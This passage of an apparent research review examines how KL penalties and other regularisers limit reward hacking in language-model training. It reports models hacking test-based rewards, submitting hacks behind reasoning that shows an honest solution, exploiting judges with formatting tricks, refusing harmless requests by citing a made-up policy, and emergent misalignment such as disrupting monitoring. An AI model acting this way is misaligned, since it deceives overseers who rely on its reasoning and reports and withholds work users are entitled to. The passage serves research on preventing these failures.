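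In the main experiment, the researchers tried a $\beta$ of 0, 0.005 and 0.02, and all four models learned to hack at most of these values. In one run, a 32-billion-parameter model learned to hack and later lost the behaviour. A wider set of runs with that model also included a $\beta$ of 0.1, and in these runs a weaker penalty led to hacking sooner and more consistently.

The odds rule from the earlier section on KL guarantees shows how weak these penalties are. With $\beta$ at 0.02, a reward lead of 0.2 points multiplies a response's odds by about 22,000, and passing the tests earned 4 points. The rule is only approximate here because the training algorithm rescales rewards, but the rescaling is far too small to offset a difference this large.

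The penalty may also have made the hacking harder to detect. The models wrote out their reasoning before answering, and the system prompt required this reasoning to match the answer. In some runs, the model worked through a genuine algorithm for the problem but then submitted a hack. For the 7-billion-parameter model, this mismatch was substantially more common with $\beta$ at 0.02 than with no penalty, although the hacking rates were similar. The 32-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern.

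A plausible explanation is that the penalty counts every token. Reasoning openly about a hack changes many tokens, while adding a line that exits early changes only a few. The model may therefore get the reward with the smallest penalty by keeping its usual reasoning and changing only the code. Golechha and colleagues do not claim to have shown that the penalty causes the mismatch, since they compared only a couple of pairs of runs and did not repeat them with more random seeds. If it does, developers who monitor a model's reasoning for hacking would lose some of their warning while the penalty appears to be keeping the model's text normal.

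### Why divergence alone cannot identify a hack

Suppose a grader accepts two kinds of answer, A and B. In one world A is correct and B is a hack, and in another the reverse is true. The grader gives the same rewards in both worlds, so the training record is the same. Any rule that uses only the policy and the grader must therefore make the same update in both. An update that reduces hacks in the first world reduces correct answers in the second.

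*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) uses this argument to prove that no such rule can guarantee fewer hacks without also risking the loss of correct answers. A KL penalty is one of these rules, because it limits how far the policy moves but uses no information about which accepted answers are right.

The proof concerns guarantees that hold no matter which accepted answers are wrong, but developers often have some idea which ones are wrong. Zhao and colleagues' untrained model never used the hack, so keeping the trained model close to it was a good way to avoid the hack. The penalty is less useful when the reference policy already cheats. In the previous section's example, a coding model solved tasks honestly six times as often as it cheated, and training with a KL penalty left that ratio unchanged.

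*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) reports a case where a KL penalty did harm by preserving the reference policy's ratio of honest to hacked answers. Training without a strong penalty lowered the share of hacks among accepted answers by about 10 percentage points. Raising the penalty coefficient $\beta$ to 0.3 cancelled that improvement, and accuracy fell from 98% to 82%. A KL penalty helps only if the reference policy's ratio is better than the one training would otherwise reach.

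Moya and colleagues propose checking whether some of the accepted answers are correct, then adjusting each update to make known hacks less likely and correct answers more likely. In an experiment with a language model, correctness fell as the grader's reward rose, and the method reversed that decline. The method requires a trustworthy way to check answers, but only for a sample of them.

### Successes and failures with learned judges

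The clearest successes for the KL penalty come from *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, in which Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) tuned the penalty's strength separately for each task. They trained two small Qwen models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. One reward came from a program that checked the answer and its format, and the other from a language model that could see the correct solution and graded each answer from 1 to 5. The table gives accuracy on new problems.

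| Training | Program, 0.5B model | Program, 1.5B model | Judge, 0.5B model | Judge, 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

Without a penalty, models learned to exploit the judge with extra brackets and invented formatting tags, and the larger model's accuracy fell to 1.9%. A KL penalty prevented this exploitation, and the larger model reached 55.5%, 18 points above its starting accuracy. When a program checked the answers instead, the same kind of penalty brought no benefit and reduced the smaller model's accuracy by 8 points.

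The KL penalty also helped with ordinary reward models. On general instructions, a separate language model preferred a 3-billion-parameter model's answers to reference answers 26% of the time before reinforcement learning, 44% after training without a penalty and 53% with one. The penalty also helped two smaller models, but by less.

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B against a 14-billion-parameter judge that gives a score from 0 to 9 without reasoning first. They measured the result with gpt-oss-120b, the much larger model that had supplied the judge's training data. KL penalty weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 all led to much the same reward hacking as no penalty. This agrees with Gao and colleagues' finding that the penalty acted like early stopping.

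The two sets of results are not directly comparable. Ackermann and colleagues' mathematics judge had access to the right answer, so much of its reward was sound, whereas Liu and colleagues used open-ended instructions with no correct answer. The models and lengths of training also differed. The experiments suggest that a KL penalty can work with a moderately flawed judge, but that a weight of 0.1 does not guarantee that it will.

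Liu and colleagues also found that such tests can miss hacking. They trained Llama without a KL penalty against judges that reason before scoring. It learned to refuse harmless requests, cite a made-up policy that forbade them, and praise its own refusal. Gpt-oss-120b scored these answers highly. On a public creative writing benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, the trained Llama scored 90%, on a scale where Gemini 2.0 Flash scores 50%. Researchers who use a language model to measure gold reward could mistake this kind of hacking for success.

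A KL penalty gave only a little protection when models were rewarded for their own certainty, with no outside check. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) reports that a weight of 0.005 delayed but did not prevent a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model's collapse towards short, uniform replies. In a 7-billion-parameter coding model, the same weight kept replies more varied when two of the certainty measures were used as rewards, but did not substantially improve final accuracy.

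### Gradient regularisation and reference resets

Ackermann and colleagues' own method does not use a reference policy at all. It is based on the idea that a hack often sits on a narrow peak of the proxy reward, where a small change to the response would lower the score sharply. If the gold reward changes more smoothly than that, a narrow peak is a sign of error. *Gradient regularisation* steers training away from such peaks by maximising

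$$J(\phi)-\gamma\,\lVert\nabla_\phi J(\phi)\rVert^2$$

where $J$ is the average proxy reward, $\phi$ stands for the policy's weights and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the regularisation. The gradient $\nabla_\phi J$ measures how quickly the reward changes as the weights change. The extra calculation raised the time for each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds in one experiment, but generating the responses took over 7 seconds, so the method added little to the total.

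Gradient regularisation did better than the KL penalty in every column of the GSM8K table. On general instructions, it raised the 3-billion-parameter model's win rate to 59%, compared with 53% for the KL penalty. It also beat training without a penalty when a program checked the answers. The model trained without a penalty had over-optimised the easy reward for correct formatting.

The mathematical argument for the method assumes continuous actions with bell-curve noise, which language models do not have. Ackermann and colleagues also point out that their method might favour a wrong answer that sits on a broad, flat peak.

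A later experiment suggests that gradient regularisation can fail with some loopholes. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems with a loophole in the prompt, using a KL weight of 0.001 in every run. They measured gold reward on problems with the loophole removed.

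| Training | Highest gold reward | After one pass through the data | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty only | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0 |
| With gradient regularisation | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0 |
| With trusted directions (rank 5) | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.53 |

Gradient regularisation slowed but did not stop the collapse, and a KL penalty this weak did no better. A loophole available in every prompt could well form the kind of broad peak that Ackermann and colleagues warned about, though Deng and colleagues did not test this explanation.

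Deng and colleagues' alternative first trains the model briefly on clean examples and records the main directions in which its weights move. During reinforcement learning, it discards the part of each update that lies outside those directions. This kept gold reward stable in their experiment, which they call preliminary. The method needs clean examples of the task, and it could block useful learning that those examples don't cover.

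*Reference resets* keep the KL penalty but periodically replace the reference policy with the current one. The closed-form solution implies that this should only weaken the penalty. Each round multiplies a response's probability by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, so $i$ complete rounds multiply it by a factor proportional to $e^{ir/\beta}$, which is the same as dividing $\beta$ by $i$ from the start.

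In practice, resets did much better than a weaker penalty. Ackermann and colleagues tested them on summaries of Reddit posts, with an 8-billion-parameter reward model supplying the gold reward. For a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, the win rate against reference summaries was 62% with a tuned KL penalty and 78% with resets, and no fixed $\beta$ matched the resets. Two of the three other models also gained, by 8 and 16 points, and the third model's win rate did not change.

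Ackermann and colleagues attribute this to changes late in each round. After the reward levels off, the gradient shrinks, the policy settles on a flatter peak and the reward model becomes more accurate on the policy's responses. They found that these changes occurred together, which supports the explanation but doesn't prove it. Resets also carry the risk, noted in the previous section, that a policy that has already learned to hack becomes the new reference.

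### Similar actions can lead to different states

The penalties discussed so far compare the probabilities of a model's actions. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue that developers should instead compare the situations those actions lead to.

They define a proxy reward as *$r$-correlated* with the gold reward if their correlation is $r>0$ over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Elsewhere, the two rewards may differ by any amount. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less gold reward than the reference policy. For example, average speed is a good proxy for short journeys when people drive normally. In a traffic simulator, though, self-driving cars learned to raise the average by blocking the entrances to a motorway, so that cars already on it moved freely while those on the slip roads waited indefinitely.

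Another of their simulators models patients with type 1 diabetes. The gold reward is the patient's health, but the proxy puts more weight on the cost of insulin. A policy can become slightly more likely to give slightly less insulin while its actions at each moment stay close to the reference policy's. The shortfalls accumulate, and the patient's blood glucose ends up far outside the healthy range.

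A simple random process shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a quantity rises or falls by 1 at each step, with equal probability under the old policy but with a 55% chance of rising under the new one. The KL divergence is only 0.005 nats per step. After 1,000 steps, the quantity has risen by 100 on average under the new policy, while the probability of a rise that large under the old policy is less than 0.1%.

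Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalise divergence between the two policies' *occupancy measures*. A policy's occupancy measure is the share of time it spends in each state and taking each action there, with later steps usually counting for less. Developers cannot calculate this divergence directly, so they estimate it by training a second neural network to distinguish the two policies' states.

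They compared the two approaches in four simulated environments, trying several penalty strengths for each. The table shows each penalty's improvement over the reference policy as a share of the improvement from training on the gold reward itself, so zero means no improvement.

| Environment | KL, actions | Chi-squared, actions | KL, occupancy | Chi-squared, occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 70% | 73% | 76% | 84% |
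| Pandemic restrictions | 1% | 0% | 21% | 16% |
| Blood glucose | −3% | −8% | 81% | 86% |
| Watering tomatoes (a toy task) | 18% | 14% | 45% | 124% |

Training without a penalty led to severe hacking in all four settings. In the glucose simulator, it lowered the gold reward from −73,000 to −599,000. The action penalties prevented hacking, but for glucose and pandemic restrictions they did so only by stopping the policies from learning. With occupancy penalties, the policies avoided hacking and still improved. The figure above 100% is possible because training on the gold reward did not find the best policy.

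These are each method's best results, because Laidlaw and colleagues chose the penalty strength that gave the highest gold reward, which developers could not do in practice. However, the occupancy penalties worked over a wider range of strengths.

For a chatbot that gives a single reply, the state is just the prompt, so the two kinds of penalty are equivalent. They differ when a model acts over many turns or uses tools. Each of the agent's actions may then look ordinary even though their combined effect is unusual, as with the small reductions in insulin.

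### Chi-squared in place of KL

Laidlaw and colleagues also recommend replacing KL with the chi-squared divergence, which averages the probability ratio itself instead of its logarithm:

$$\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\!\left[\frac{\mu_\pi}{\mu_{\text{ref}}}-1\right]$$

Here $\mu_\pi$ and $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ are the two policies' occupancy measures. For single replies, they can be replaced by the response probabilities $\pi$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

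The main advantage of a chi-squared penalty over KL is protection against rare, overrated responses. In the best policy under chi-squared, a response's probability relative to the reference policy grows linearly with its reward, whereas under KL it grows exponentially. For a fair comparison, suppose each penalty is set so that a response with a 0.2-point lead over one equally likely alternative rises from 50% to 88%. This takes a $\beta$ of 0.1 for KL and about 0.066 for chi-squared. If the reward model then overrates a one-in-a-million response by 1.4 points, the best policy writes it more than half the time under KL, but only about 12 times in a million under chi-squared. The drawback is that chi-squared makes it just as hard to learn a good response that the reference policy almost never writes.

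The chi-squared divergence also gives a guarantee. If gains are measured in standard deviations of each reward under the reference policy, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

$$\text{gain in gold reward}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{r}\Big(\text{gain in proxy reward}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big)$$

The proof splits the proxy reward into $r$ times the gold reward plus an error that is uncorrelated with it and has variance $1-r^2$. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, a change of policy can raise the average error by at most $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$. Any gain in proxy reward beyond that must come from the gold reward.

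The conditions for this guarantee are demanding. By the same inequality, proxy reward can rise by at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, so the bound is positive only if the policy achieves more than a fraction $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ of that maximum. This fraction is 87% when the correlation $r$ is 0.5, and 44% when it is 0.9. The policy must also never enter a state that the reference policy never visits.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, call the worst-case guarantee weak and derive the exact worst case over all gold rewards with the given correlation:

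$$r\,m-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-m^2}$$

where $m$ is the gain in proxy reward. This changes how policies rank against one another, and it implies a much stronger penalty when the correlation is low. But both bounds are positive for exactly the same policies, so the new one does not certify any additional policy as better than the reference. In five environments, policies trained on the new objective had better worst-case returns than those from Laidlaw and colleagues' method. One would expect this, because the new objective maximises the worst case directly. They also had higher and steadier average rewards over a wide range of correlations.

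The evidence that chi-squared penalties work better than KL penalties in RLHF itself is weak. Laidlaw and colleagues used a large reward model as the gold reward and a small one as the proxy. The gold reward was 16.37 for the reference policy, 9.16 after training without a penalty, 16.81 with a KL penalty and 16.94 with a chi-squared penalty. Both penalties prevented the collapse and improved somewhat on the reference policy. The difference of 0.13 between them is smaller than the standard deviation of the KL results across random seeds (0.27), though the chi-squared results varied less (0.07).

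Huang, Zhan and Xie (2024) prove in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that KL regularisation is too weak to prevent over-optimisation when a policy learns from a fixed set of comparisons. They change one line of DPO, a direct alignment method, so that it also penalises chi-squared divergence. The number of comparisons needed for a good result then depends on how well the data cover one good policy, rather than every policy that training might reach. This matters because a fixed dataset cannot cover everything an optimised policy might write. Laidlaw and colleagues describe this work as mainly theoretical, so the guarantee is better established than any practical advantage.

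### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in general. For instance, a model trained to write insecure code may suggest self-harm in response to an everyday question. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*, and learning to hack rewards can also cause it.

A KL penalty defends effectively against emergent misalignment during supervised fine-tuning. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on four sets of subtly harmful answers, with and without a KL penalty of weight 0.1. A language model then judged the fine-tuned model's replies to general questions and to new questions from the same field as the training data.

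| Training data | Misaligned replies, general questions | Misaligned replies, same field |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0% → 0.4% | 52% → 26% |
| Legal advice | 25.3% → 2.2% | 23% → 9% |
| Medical advice | 19.8% → 1.6% | 52% → 36% |
| Security advice | 26.3% → 2.0% | 17% → 7% |

The penalty removed more than 90% of the general misalignment in each case, and the replies became more coherent. It also weakened the behaviour that the data taught directly, but by a much smaller proportion, so it did not simply slow all learning equally. Each figure comes from a single run.

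The KL penalty's effect on harmless learning depended on the task. Kaczér and colleagues invented algebra problems in which the symbols for addition, subtraction, multiplication and division swap meanings. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy from about zero to between 30% and 38% on the three swapped versions. With the KL penalty, the model scored exactly what it had before training. But on questions in Faroese, a language the model barely knew, accuracy rose from zero to 45% with the penalty and 42% without it. In reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a 3-billion-parameter model improved from 66% to 88% with the penalty and to 91% without it.

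A penalty of this strength therefore allows substantial learning on realistic tasks, but can completely prevent a model from learning a task that contradicts its earlier training. Mixing in a small amount of well-chosen ordinary data avoided this problem. Kaczér and colleagues selected examples that were much less predictable to misaligned models than to the original model, and left out refusals. Adding these examples, in an amount equal to 5% of the fine-tuning data, reduced general misalignment to between 0.3% and 1.5%, and the model learned the swapped symbols normally. It gave incoherent replies more often than with the KL penalty, but less often than with no defence.

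It is less clear that a KL penalty prevents emergent misalignment caused by reward hacking. Golechha and colleagues tested their trained models for behaviour such as disrupting a monitoring system or framing a colleague. In two of the runs they highlight, a 7-billion-parameter model had an average misalignment score of 4.0% with no penalty and 4.3% with $\beta$ at 0.02. Other runs showed some signs of more misalignment without a penalty, but the results were inconsistent across models and tests.

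The protection may also disappear once the penalty is removed. According to Kaczér and colleagues, Soligo and colleagues found in 2026 that a KL penalty suppresses emergent misalignment, but that a small amount of further training without the penalty is enough for the narrow behaviour to spread. A developer who fine-tunes a model with the penalty therefore cannot count on the protection lasting if someone else trains the model further.
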